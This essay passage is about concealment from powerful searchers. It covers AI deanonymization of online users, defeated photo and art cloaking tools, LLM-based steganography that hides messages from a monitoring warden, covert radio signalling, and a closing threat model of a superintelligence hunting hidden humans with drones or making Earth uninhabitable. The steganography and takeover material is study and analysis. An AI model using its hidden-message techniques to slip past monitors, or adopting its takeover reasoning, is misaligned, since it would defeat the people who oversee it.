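Better inference can also expose more people in data that has not changed. In 2006 Netflix released anonymous film ratings for a competition, and researchers soon matched some of them to named reviewers. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

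AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify people, but that is weak protection. Lermen points out in the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that summarising a profile or ranking candidates looks like ordinary use. People can also remove the safeguards from models they run themselves.

### Photographs that wait for a better recogniser

A face-recognition program converts each picture into a list of numbers and looks for the stored picture with the most similar list. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) slightly alter a user's photographs before the user posts them. People hardly notice the changes, but they make the program compute the wrong numbers. If a stalker or the police later photograph the user, the new picture should not match the ones online.

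Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that altering photographs could not give lasting protection. Once someone has copied a picture, its owner can't change the alteration, so it has to defeat every facial recognition program that anyone builds while the person is still recognisable from the picture. Faces change slowly enough that a program trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can still recognise that person at 30.

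The researchers tested the tools on 20 celebrities, one at a time, in a collection of 530. An ordinary recogniser misidentified 55% to 77% of new photographs of the protected celebrities, compared with 8% for everyone else. The researchers then ran the tools on other celebrities' pictures and trained the recogniser to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. Its error rate for protected celebrities fell to the average for everyone. Any searcher could do this, because a tool offered to the public is available to searchers too. The researchers also trained a detector that found 99.8% of altered pictures, so using a tool could draw attention.

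A searcher could also succeed just by waiting. Fawkes failed against MagFace, a recogniser published eight months after it. LowKey failed against one that the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released the same month as LowKey. Updating the tool didn't protect pictures altered with the old version. The new version of Fawkes completely defeated the recogniser it targeted, but if half of a person's pictures carried the old version's changes, the recogniser's error rate was only 6%. Even one unaltered picture could undo much of the protection, and most people already have some online.

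Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that using neatly cropped portraits of celebrities may have made the recogniser's task easier. But such tools are likely to fail for a more basic reason. The user's friends can still recognise the altered picture, so it still contains the information that identifies the face, and a program that recognises faces as people do will find it. To remove that information, the user would have to blur or replace the face, which defeats the purpose of most photographs.

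Researchers are still developing new tools. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports success against ten recognition models, but tests on existing models can't establish how well today's pictures will work against later models. Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera is better placed, because the recogniser's maker has to build it before the person chooses the disguise. But the searcher can keep the recording and try again with a better program.

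### Artists against image generators

Artists have used similar tools to stop image generators from learning their style. The best known is Glaze, which artists had downloaded more than 740,000 times by June 2023. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced it, concedes that staying ahead of future methods is inherently difficult, and that generators could still learn from an artist's older, unprotected works.

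Other researchers soon found ways to remove the changes. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team replied that two of these methods reduced image quality. The team also released Glaze 2.0, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that the new version resisted removal no better than the earlier one. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examines a later removal method, LightShed, which estimates the changes a tool has made and subtracts them.

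By 2026, ordinary image-editing models could strip the protection when given requests as simple as "Denoise the image". Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested this on six kinds of protection, including Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. After a generator had trained on 19 Mist-protected pictures by Van Gogh, a classifier listed Van Gogh among its three best guesses for 1.3% of the generator's output. Cleaning the pictures with a specialised tool before training raised this to 48.2%, and cleaning them with an ordinary editing model raised it to 74.6%.

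Newer and larger editing models generally removed more of the protection. The most resistant protection was VINE, an invisible watermark that a detector still found in 88% of pictures after editing. But cropping away 0.7% of each picture reduced that share to less than 7%. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design a protection that would withstand their own method, and failed.

They did not test Glaze itself, but people who remove protection are clearly ahead of those who add it. Even a much better tool would protect only pictures that artists haven't yet published.

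### Posting less

Posting less makes people harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users across two sets of film forums using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, they identified 3.1% of users who had discussed just one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Part of this difference may come from how much the users wrote about each film.

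Which details people leave out matters more than how many. *RAT-Bench* (2026) points out that an anonymisation tool can remove many common details, such as gender or living in a big city, and still miss a birth date or the name of a small town. But a rare detail is often the reason for posting, so someone asking for advice about an unusual illness has to mention it.

Opening a new account gives only partial protection, because AI can sometimes link it to the old one. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two parts, discarded a year of comments between them and treated the parts as separate accounts. With 10,000 candidates, they matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Each part contained at least 100 comments, so someone who used a new account only a few times would be harder to match.

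Lermen advises people to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. The test is sensible for today's models but too lenient for a searcher more capable than any such team.

### Adding false details

Wen and Li took 143 of their artificial interviews, chosen from those in which at least one model had identified the person, and replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones. They compared this method with two common ways of anonymising text. The table shows how often an older, weaker model and one of the strongest identified the person, along with the average for all 12 set-ups.

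| Change to the interview | GPT-4.1 Mini with search | Kimi K3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Names of people, places and organisations masked | 26.6% | 85.3% | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 18.9% | 65.0% | 45.9% |
| Identifying facts replaced with false ones | 15.4% | 56.6% | 34.2% |

False details worked best, although at least one model still identified the person in 99 of the 143 interviews. Several models noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors because the other facts fitted the right person so well.

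A few true facts can outweigh many false ones. Suppose a searcher knows that half of an account's details are invented, and each detail would fit one person in 100. A true detail multiplies the odds for the right person by about 50, while an invented one only halves them. Five true and five invented details together would multiply the odds by nearly 10 million. This assumes that the searcher can check every detail and that the inventions are random. Inventions that all pointed to the same wrong person would be much more effective. But that person, an innocent stranger, might then suffer for what the hider wrote.

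Lying also causes problems for the hider. People who invent their job or medical history get advice that doesn't fit their real situation, and they have to keep the story consistent for years.

### Rewriting by machine

Changing only the style of a text does little to hide who wrote it. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, studied services that pass users' questions to an AI company without revealing who sent them. The company may still recognise users by comparing the questions with conversations it already has under their names. Rewriting the questions in a formal style, or removing names and quirks, barely reduced the share of users it could identify, because the subjects they asked about still identified them. Recognising one conversation was also enough to identify a user, so the rewriting had to work on all of them.

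Rewriting works much better if it removes revealing content. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 of the Anthropic interviews that AI agents had already linked to particular people. Their system, AURA, uses a model with web access to find details that could identify the speaker, then replaces them with vaguer ones. The researchers had three AI models try to identify the speaker from each version, and measured how much useful information about the speakers and their views remained.

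| Method | People identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names and other explicit identifiers removed | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Words replaced at random, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA made most of these people unidentifiable to the models tested, but lost about a quarter of the information. Li and colleagues warn that stronger models might still identify some of them. However, no later model can read a detail that AURA deleted, unless the original is public. This makes deletion more durable than Fawkes's changes to a photograph, which leave the face in the picture.

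### Blending into a crowd

Hiding in a larger crowd helps surprisingly little. When Lermen and colleagues used AI models to match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, the models found 68.3% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Each tenfold increase in the crowd protected only about another 9% of people. If the trend continued, the models would still find 27% among 100 million candidates and about 10% among 8 billion. These extrapolations are very rough and apply to people who had made little effort to hide.

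Pham and colleagues identified 50% to 75% of users in a group of about 30 programmers, but at most about 10% in groups of 500 to 1,500 general users. In both cases, they accepted a 10% risk of mistaking a stranger for a known user. The programmers also had nearly four times as many conversations each, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference.

A hider can also create a few decoys. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), an AI research assistant researched invented questions alongside the user's real one. This made the real question harder to guess for an eavesdropper who could see only which websites the assistant visited. Researching the invented questions takes extra computing.

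## Hidden messages, where concealment can be proved

For a few methods of sending secret messages, mathematicians have proved a limit on what any searcher can learn from the messages, however intelligent it is and however much computing it can do. People who post under a pseudonym, by contrast, can't know how much a better program will one day find in their words. Cryptographers traditionally call two people who exchange secret messages Alice and Bob. Here they are the hiders, and the searcher is anyone who intercepts what they send.

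### A key as long as the message

The one-time pad is the simplest method with such a proof. Alice and Bob meet in private and write down a long list of random letters, called the key. Each keeps a copy. To encrypt a message, Alice counts A as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z as 25. She adds each letter of the message to the next letter of the key, going back to A after Z. If the message is EAST and the next four letters of the key are LWDJ, she sends PWVC. Bob subtracts the same four letters to recover EAST, and both destroy that part of the key.

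A searcher who intercepts PWVC can try every possible key. Here are four of them.

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| LWDJ | EAST |
| TSDJ | WEST |
| XDVE | STAY |
| KLRY | FLEE |

There are 456,976 four-letter keys, and each decrypts PWVC to a different message, so the list of results contains every four-letter message exactly once. Alice picked the key at random, so each of those messages had the same chance of producing PWVC. A searcher that thought EAST was 90% likely before it saw PWVC should still think so afterwards. A superintelligence could finish the list sooner, but nothing in the list shows which message is right. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, defined this property in 1949 and called it perfect secrecy.

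The proof holds only if Alice never reuses any part of the key and the key is truly random. If she uses the same stretch of key for two messages, a searcher can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages. If the messages are long, very few pairs of sensible texts fit that difference. If Alice's computer instead generates a key of a million letters from a 128-bit starting number, there are only 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a searcher with unlimited computing could try them all and find the one that gives readable text.

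### Hiding that a message exists

PWVC is obviously not English, so the searcher learns that Alice has a secret, though not what it is. Steganography is the craft of hiding the existence of a message. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) gives a measure, which he first presented in 1998, of how well Alice has done this. In his illustration, Alice and Bob are prisoners who may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The pad's perfect secrecy is useless to them, since "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption".

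Another of Cachin's examples shows that a secret's content can stay hidden even when its existence is certain to be detected. Suppose Alice's ordinary messages are strings of 1,000 random bits that always contain an even number of 1s. She encrypts one secret bit with a one-time pad, puts it in place of the first bit and adjusts the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. The warden cannot tell what the secret bit is, but can be certain that Alice is hiding something just by counting the 1s, even though she has changed at most two of the 1,000 bits.

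The measure is the relative entropy between ordinary traffic and traffic that carries hidden messages:

D = Σ P(c) × log₂(P(c)/Q(c))

The sum runs over every possible message c. P(c) is the probability of that message in ordinary traffic, and Q(c) is its probability when Alice is hiding something. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, and D is the average of its logarithm over ordinary traffic. When the two distributions are identical, D is 0 and the warden can only guess, like a missile defence facing perfectly matched balloons. When D is above 0, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner still misses a hidden message with probability at least 2 to the power of −D.

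D is 0 only if Alice sends each message exactly as often as she would if she had nothing to hide. In Cachin's simplest scheme, she and Bob divide the messages she might ordinarily send into two groups, labeled 0 and 1, with equal total probability. To send a secret 0 or 1, she encrypts it with a random one-bit key and picks an ordinary message from the group whose label matches the result. The encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every message keeps its usual probability.

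Language models make this workable for text because they give a probability for every possible next word. Software normally picks the next word at random according to those probabilities, but Alice can use her encrypted bits to choose it instead. If the model gives "rain" and "snow" a 50% chance each, she writes "rain" for 0 and "snow" for 1, and Bob runs the same model to read the bit back. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes a method by de Witt and colleagues that preserves the model's probabilities exactly, even when they are unequal. The method needs a lot of computation and sometimes gets individual bits wrong.

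This proof compares Alice's text with the model's output, but the warden will compare it with Alice's other letters. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) treats a language model as only an approximation of innocent text. If Alice usually writes short, badly spelled notes, three fluent paragraphs about the weather will give her away. She is much safer if she already sends AI-written text every day. Cachin calls the accuracy of the model for real data the crucial issue. He also offers a scheme for hiders who don't know the probabilities of their ordinary traffic, but it assumes that the traffic consists of independent repetitions of the same experiment, and letters between friends don't meet that assumption.

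Small errors in the model add up. If D is 0.01 for each message and the messages are independent, a warden who makes no false accusations misses a single message at least 99.3% of the time. That guaranteed minimum falls to 50% after 100 messages and 0.1% after 1,000. A far more capable searcher with all of Alice's past letters might also know her habits better than she does, and so notice a mismatch that her own testing could never have found.

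### Radio signals below the noise

Random noise in a radio receiver is far easier to model than a person's letters. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) used a model of this noise to work out how much Alice can transmit to Bob before a listening searcher notices that she is transmitting. They divided the transmission into n uses of the channel, each of which gives Bob and the searcher one noisy reading each.

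When Alice is silent, the searcher still receives noise, and the average power of its n readings varies by chance in proportion to 1/√n. Transmitting raises that average slightly. To stay hidden, Alice must keep the rise within the chance variation, so her power must also shrink in proportion to 1/√n. At such low power, the number of bits Bob receives per use of the channel is proportional to her power, so over n uses he receives a total proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n.

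Bash and colleagues call this the square-root law. They also prove that if the number of bits grows faster than √n, then over long enough transmissions either a simple power meter almost certainly detects Alice or Bob cannot decode her message reliably. How many bits she can send depends on the risk of detection she accepts. The table applies their formula to a case in which Bob and the searcher receive equally strong noise, and Alice is equally likely to transmit or stay silent. She wants the searcher to guess correctly whether she transmitted at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

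| Uses of the channel | Square root | Bits Alice can send | Strength of her signal compared with the noise | Time on a channel 10 kilohertz wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | About 100 | 1/3,500 | 50 seconds |
| 100 million | 10,000 | About 1,000 | 1/35,000 | 83 minutes |

A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary computer text, and 1,000 bits is about 125. Transmitting for a hundred times as long gives Alice only ten times as many characters. She can't avoid this limit by sending many short messages, because the searcher can add up its readings. If she sent 100 bits in each of 100 sessions of a million uses, a searcher with a simple power meter could use the whole record to judge whether she had been transmitting, and would be right about 84% of the time.

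This calculation does not depend on the searcher's intelligence, because Bash and colleagues assume that the searcher already uses the best possible test and knows how Alice's system works, apart from the secret she shares with Bob. Other researchers have extended the law to many other kinds of channel, including quantum ones, according to *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023).

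The searcher's equipment does matter, because Alice has to know the least noise its receiver could have. A searcher can reduce the noise by building a better receiver, moving closer or combining many receivers. If the real noise is a tenth of what Alice assumed, her guarantee no longer holds. Bash and colleagues suggest that she assume the searcher has the best receiver currently available, which is sensible against a human enemy but risky against a searcher that is good at inventing things.

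Some schemes let Alice send more than the law allows by relying on what the searcher doesn't know. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that her hidden messages can grow in proportion to n when the searcher is unsure how strong its own noise is. Alice would probably lose this extra capacity first against a better-informed searcher.

Alice and Bob also need a shared secret, as they do for the one-time pad. In the simplest version, the secret is n bits long, so they need a million random bits to hide a 100-bit message. Later work, surveyed in *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), reduced the secret to the order of √n bits. They need no secret if Bob receives Alice's signal better than the searcher does, but they can hardly count on that against a searcher with superior technology.

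### Secrets that rest on hard calculations

Most encryption on the internet works differently, because a shop and its customer have never met to exchange a key. It relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes longer. With large enough numbers, no published method can find the original two in a reasonable time.

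The searcher still has all the information it needs, since only one pair of primes multiplies to 8,633, and lacks only a fast enough way to find them. In steganography, too, some protection depends on the searcher's limited computing. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) contrasts Cachin's definition of security with one by Hopper and colleagues that covers only searchers with limited computing. If Alice chooses her "rain" and "snow" with bits from a short key and a cipher, instead of a one-time pad, her hidden messages are protected only against such searchers.

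Nobody has proved that the calculations behind everyday encryption are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many clever people have tried to find a shortcut and failed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, and that both would move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027.

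According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". People who used the affected algorithms were therefore relying on others not knowing about them, and their protection shrank when a more capable searcher found the weaknesses, although their messages had not changed. A searcher that recorded old traffic can apply the new method to it, much as it can run a new recogniser on old photographs. No such discovery could reveal the EAST in PWVC, because without the key there is nothing to calculate.

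The newer standards, meant to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics that does not share these weaknesses, but they are not immune to AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported in July that its researchers, using an AI model, had significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme for signing messages that was also designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

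The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is about the best time for AI to have become good at codebreaking, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. Those that survive will deserve more trust, unless AI succeeds in "undermining all of our hard problems altogether". This is reasonable if the codebreakers publish their results, or at least warn people. It is less comforting if only the searcher has the better AI, because the hiders could go on using an algorithm without knowing it had been broken, just as a navy could go on relying on its submarines without knowing that its enemy could detect them.

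### Two people against an AI eavesdropper

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, summarise their RAND study on whether any safeguard could hold against a superintelligence. They imagine Alice sending Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add a safeguard. AIvan starts by finding stored keys and ends by inventing new physics. Alice and Bob move their keys to devices with no network connection, put up metal shielding to block radio signals, switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad made from true randomness.

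The order makes sense, because the pad is the only one of these safeguards that would still protect an intercepted message if every calculation now thought to be hard turned out to be easy. But it still depends on the others, because the key has to be stored somewhere, and the pad is only as safe as the offline device and the shielding around it. AIvan's best plan is probably to try to steal the key rather than break the encrypted message.

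Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their conclusion as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect safety. They argue that each safeguard uses up AIvan's time, computing or energy and raises the chance that someone notices the attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* quotes a stronger claim from the full report, that AIvan's chance of success "can be reliably made into a vanishingly small chance", but nobody has tested either claim.

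*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet program got into computers that had no connection to the internet, and people can manipulate the person who holds the key to a shielded room. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics of the pad, but it is a strong objection to the whole scheme, which also depends on devices and people.

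### Keys and the people who hold them

Storing enough key is no longer difficult. A one-terabyte drive full of random data could encrypt five billion messages of 200 characters. Getting the same data to both people without the searcher copying it is harder. If Alice sends Bob the key over the internet under ordinary encryption, a searcher that can break the encryption gets the key too. Alice and Bob have to meet or use a courier they trust, preferably before the searcher takes an interest in them. For 100 people to write to one another privately, they need 4,950 keys, one for each pair. They could all share one key instead, but then a single stolen copy would expose everyone's messages.

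Bash and colleagues point out that a determined adversary can often defeat even the most robust encryption without solving any mathematical problem, for example by studying how the encrypting device physically behaves. A searcher that controls Alice's phone, or a camera behind her chair, can read the message before she encrypts it. She can avoid using the phone by encrypting a short message like EAST with pencil and paper, but the camera could still record what she writes.

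A searcher may also try to persuade people to reveal the secret. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain to work and may expose the searcher, and they suggest dividing a secret among several people who must act together. Suppose ten people each hold a piece of the key, and the searcher needs all ten. If it has an independent 50% chance of persuading each person, its chance of getting the whole key is about 1 in 1,000. If a far more persuasive searcher has a 99% chance with each, it gets the key about 90% of the time. The ten chances may also not be independent, since a threat that works on one frightened person will often work on the next.

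Dividing the key also makes it easier to lose. If each piece has a 5% chance of going missing, there is a 40% chance that at least one does, which makes the message unreadable. Once Bob has read the message, the searcher only has to persuade him to reveal it.

The proofs also assume a searcher that only listens. Cachin's warden may want to avoid accusing innocent prisoners, but a hostile machine might not. It could jam the whole radio band, or have its own language model reword every letter, which would remove any bits Alice had hidden in her choice of words. It could do either without learning whether she had hidden anything. If the searcher knew only that Alice was one of 1,000 people who might be sending secret messages, it could silence all of them. It would lose their ordinary messages, but those may have no value to it. The proofs cover only what Alice sends, and she leaves physical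 traces even when she sends nothing.

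## People hiding from a hostile superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence set out to kill everyone, and small groups of people tried to hide from it. Even if they sent no signals, they would leave physical traces, because they would have to eat, keep warm and live somewhere. Whether they stayed hidden would depend on the AI's goals, what machines it had, how long it could search and whether anyone was still fighting it. No such AI exists, so nobody can test a refuge against one.

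This section assumes the AI is trying to kill every human but leaves the air, climate and soil as they are, so it has to find each group of people. It can photograph all the land in visible and infrared light and send drones to check suspicious places. It has years to search, and it has already defeated every army that could interfere.

### What a hidden group gives off

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off nearly all of that energy as heat, at an average rate of about 100 watts. A group of 100 people therefore produces about 10 kilowatts from body heat alone. Insulation can slow the heat's escape and spread it over a larger area, but can't prevent it. The group's best hope is to make its heat and other traces resemble something common.

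| What the group can't stop producing | What might match it | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Deer, cattle or a hot spring | People return to one shelter and warm it in winter |
| Waste | Dung and rotting plants | Human sewage contains human DNA |
| Signs of a food supply | Wild plants and abandoned fields | Untended fields soon grow over, and hunting thins out the animals |
| Movement | Animal tracks | Boots, tools and daily trips for water |
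| Old records | Other missing people and empty shelters | Purchases, building work and messages from before the disaster |

The comparison with animals fits a few people who keep moving fairly well, but it fits a village poorly. One writer in *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, expects bunkers to fail but thinks people living with stone tools in a remote forest might escape notice for some time. They would have no electricity or machines to give them away, but they would still need fires.

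People could also hide among empty shelters. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) reports that Switzerland has 300,000 communal shelters. If a group hid in one, the other 299,999 could serve as empty decoys. But an occupied shelter takes in fresh air and gives out warm, damp air. To hide this, the group would have to heat and ventilate many of the empty shelters too, much as American planners meant to heat the empty MX shelters. The AI could also search every shelter with drones, and 1,000 drones spending an hour on each visit would finish in less than two weeks.

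Old records are the hardest trace to match with decoys, because people leave them before they know they will have to hide. Beckstead describes a secret bunker for the US Congress that a journalist exposed, and a private shelter company that received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 places. An AI with such records would have a list of sites and people. But if billions had already died, it might not know which of the missing were still alive.

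### Searching all the land

Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, so an image of all of it at one pixel per square metre would have 149 trillion pixels. If the AI's software wrongly flagged one pixel in a billion, a full scan would give about 149,000 false alarms, or one for every 1,000 square kilometres. Evenly spaced, they would be about 32 kilometres apart. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would take about half an hour to travel between them, so allowing an hour per alarm would leave about half an hour to look around.

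At that rate, 1,000 drones working around the clock would check every place in about six days. If the AI had already spread 100,000 drones around the world, they would finish in an hour and a half. Even 100,000 is a modest number, since *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine and Russia have deployed millions of drones. Taking the pictures might be slower than checking them. If 1,000 aircraft each flew at 300 kilometres an hour and photographed a strip one kilometre wide, they would need about three weeks to cover the Earth's land once.

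The search time also depends on the type of drone. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin thinks a small fuel-burning drone could have a range of about 1,000 kilometres, but a solar-powered one would probably travel only 10 kilometres a day. The search would take more than 15 months with 1,000 solar drones and about five days with 100,000.

Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of such a system, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table assumes one hour per place throughout.

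| False alarms | Places to check | Time with 1,000 drones | Time with 100,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per billion pixels | 149,000 | 6 days | 1.5 hours |
| 1 per 10 million | 14.9 million | 1.7 years | 6 days |
| 1 per million | 149 million | 17 years | 2 months |
| 1 per 100,000 | 1.49 billion | 170 years | 1.7 years |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if the software couldn't tell people from the world's 1.5 billion or so cattle. But the alarms would be only about 300 metres apart, and a drone could recognise a cow at a glance. At one minute per alarm, 100,000 drones would check them all in about ten days.

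The AI could also remove many false alarms by scanning again before sending drones. If the errors were random, a second scan with one error per million pixels would flag only about 149 of the 149 million places flagged by the first. A hot spring would look much the same in both scans, so lasting features of the landscape give better cover than random errors do.

These figures assume that the hidden group triggers an alarm. People deep in a cave might not, and then no drone would visit them, however quickly the AI worked through its list. The AI could send machines into the caves, or make its software flag fainter signs, which would cause more false alarms. A group therefore gains more from staying below the alarm threshold than from adding to the list of places to check.

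### How many decoys it would take

Each convincing decoy uses up one of the AI's checks, which we assume takes a drone an hour. The hiders would need nearly 9 million decoys to delay the search by a year if the AI had 1,000 drones, and nearly 900 million if it had 100,000.

Suppose 100 people each built ten decoys a day, perhaps small covered fires that looked like camps from above. If none of the fires went out, they would have 365,000 decoys after a year. A fleet of 1,000 drones could check them all in about two weeks, and a fleet of 100,000 could do it in less than four hours.

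The value of the decoys also depends on how many false alarms the AI already gets from the landscape. If it gets 149,000, the group's decoys would more than triple the length of the search. If it gets 149 million, they would lengthen it by only a quarter of 1%. Decoys therefore help most against a searcher with few drones and software good enough to raise few false alarms, but a superintelligence that controlled the world's factories would soon have enough drones.

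Building decoys also exposes the builders, who have to walk to each site and leave tracks. If they stay close to home, the AI can tell where to look from the cluster of decoys. People could instead scatter decoys across continents before any AI turned hostile, but their plans and purchases would be in old records that the AI could search.

### Islands, submarines and bunkers

Most research on refuges concerns catastrophes other than a hostile superintelligence. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) examines what a refuge needs to keep a small population alive and let it rebuild civilisation. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* ranks Australia as the best island refuge from a pandemic, ahead of New Zealand and Iceland. Australia can't be hidden, but a refuge from a pandemic doesn't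 have to be secret as long as it keeps the virus out.

Beckstead classes runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" scenario, in which a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are slightly more hopeful. They suggest that a hostile AI might decide that seeking out small, remote groups would take too many resources if those groups posed no immediate risk to it, though they add that this judgment might change over time.

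Checking remote places has already become much cheaper. Germany used uninhabited islands as secret bases during the Second World War, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean, to see whether Germans were hiding there. A long-range drone could now check the island for far less than it cost to send a warship and its crew.

Turchin and Green think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands would make suitable refuges. They look for a remote island with fertile soil, fresh water, high ground and a sheltered harbour. An AI could apply the same criteria and search the best islands first. Choosing an island at random would make people's location less predictable, but most islands could not feed them.

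Islands work better as refuges in another of the paper's scenarios, in which a faulty command or a computer virus makes an army of drones attack people indiscriminately. Survivors on an island without robots could wait until the drones ran out of fuel or ammunition, whereas a superintelligence could build more drones.

Submarines and bunkers would hide people for only a limited time. Beckstead says an American nuclear submarine usually carries more than 100 people and can stay submerged for over 90 days. Turchin puts the endurance of nuclear submarines at six months or more. He thinks bunkers could stay sealed for months but not much longer, and notes that small drones could get in through the air ducts. The Swiss shelters hold food for four and a half months.

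As with hidden nuclear forces, the time gained by hiding is useful only if something improves before it runs out. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green propose using submarines to save a small part of humanity, who would later rebuild civilisation. That plan makes sense for a pandemic that ends on its own. But a hostile AI that still controlled the surface could watch the harbours and wait. The crew could not safely check whether it had stopped looking, because radioing for news might reveal their position.

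Rebuilding would expose people in hiding, because farms, roads and furnaces are easy to see. The AI might not ignore a growing town, even if it had ignored a few hungry people. Scattering into many groups would make it more likely that somebody survived, as long as finding one group did not lead the AI to the rest.

### Killing without finding

Hiding would not protect people if the AI made the whole planet uninhabitable. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would easily defeat humanity in any conflict. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the most likely outcome is an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end"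 and wipes out humanity along the way. They say the book's title is not meant to express complete certainty.

If a superintelligence made the Earth uninhabitable, no refuge on the planet would survive, and the AI would never have to look for anyone. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss technologies from their book's story, including one that uses the oceans as a coolant until they boil. They explain in *Resources for Part II* that the story is not a prediction, but they think the outcome is easier to foresee than the path to it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that an AI that surrounded the Sun with machines to collect its energy would leave the Earth to freeze.

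AISafety.info, in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, uses this argument to answer forecasters who think killing nearly everyone would be incredibly difficult because many people live in remote places. Those people might escape a nuclear or biological attack, and the AI might not bother to pursue them. But its industry could keep doubling, much faster than human industry does, until its waste heat reached them.

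By a rough calculation, the best refuges would gain people little time. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. The heat the planet radiates into space rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, so to raise the average temperature from 15°C to 57°C, industry would have to release about 4,300 times as much heat as humanity does now. That is about 12 doublings, or 12 years if industry doubles every year.

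Turchin and Green think people might survive a brief period at about that temperature on the Himalayan plateau or on mountainous polar islands. But after two more doublings the average would be well above 100°C, so the best refuges on Earth would outlast the rest by about two years. Before then, the heat would drive survivors towards the poles and the highest ground, leaving the AI much less land to search.

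This calculation assumes that the AI uses fusion or another energy source that adds to the heat Earth gets from the Sun, that it keeps its industry on Earth, and that the atmosphere traps the same share of heat as it does now. An AI that moved its factories into space would warm the planet far less. The objection is therefore strong against an AI that expands without limit on Earth, but it doesn't apply to every AI that might take control.

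### Would the AI finish the job?

An AI that cared even very slightly about people might spare them, because keeping them alive would require so little. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

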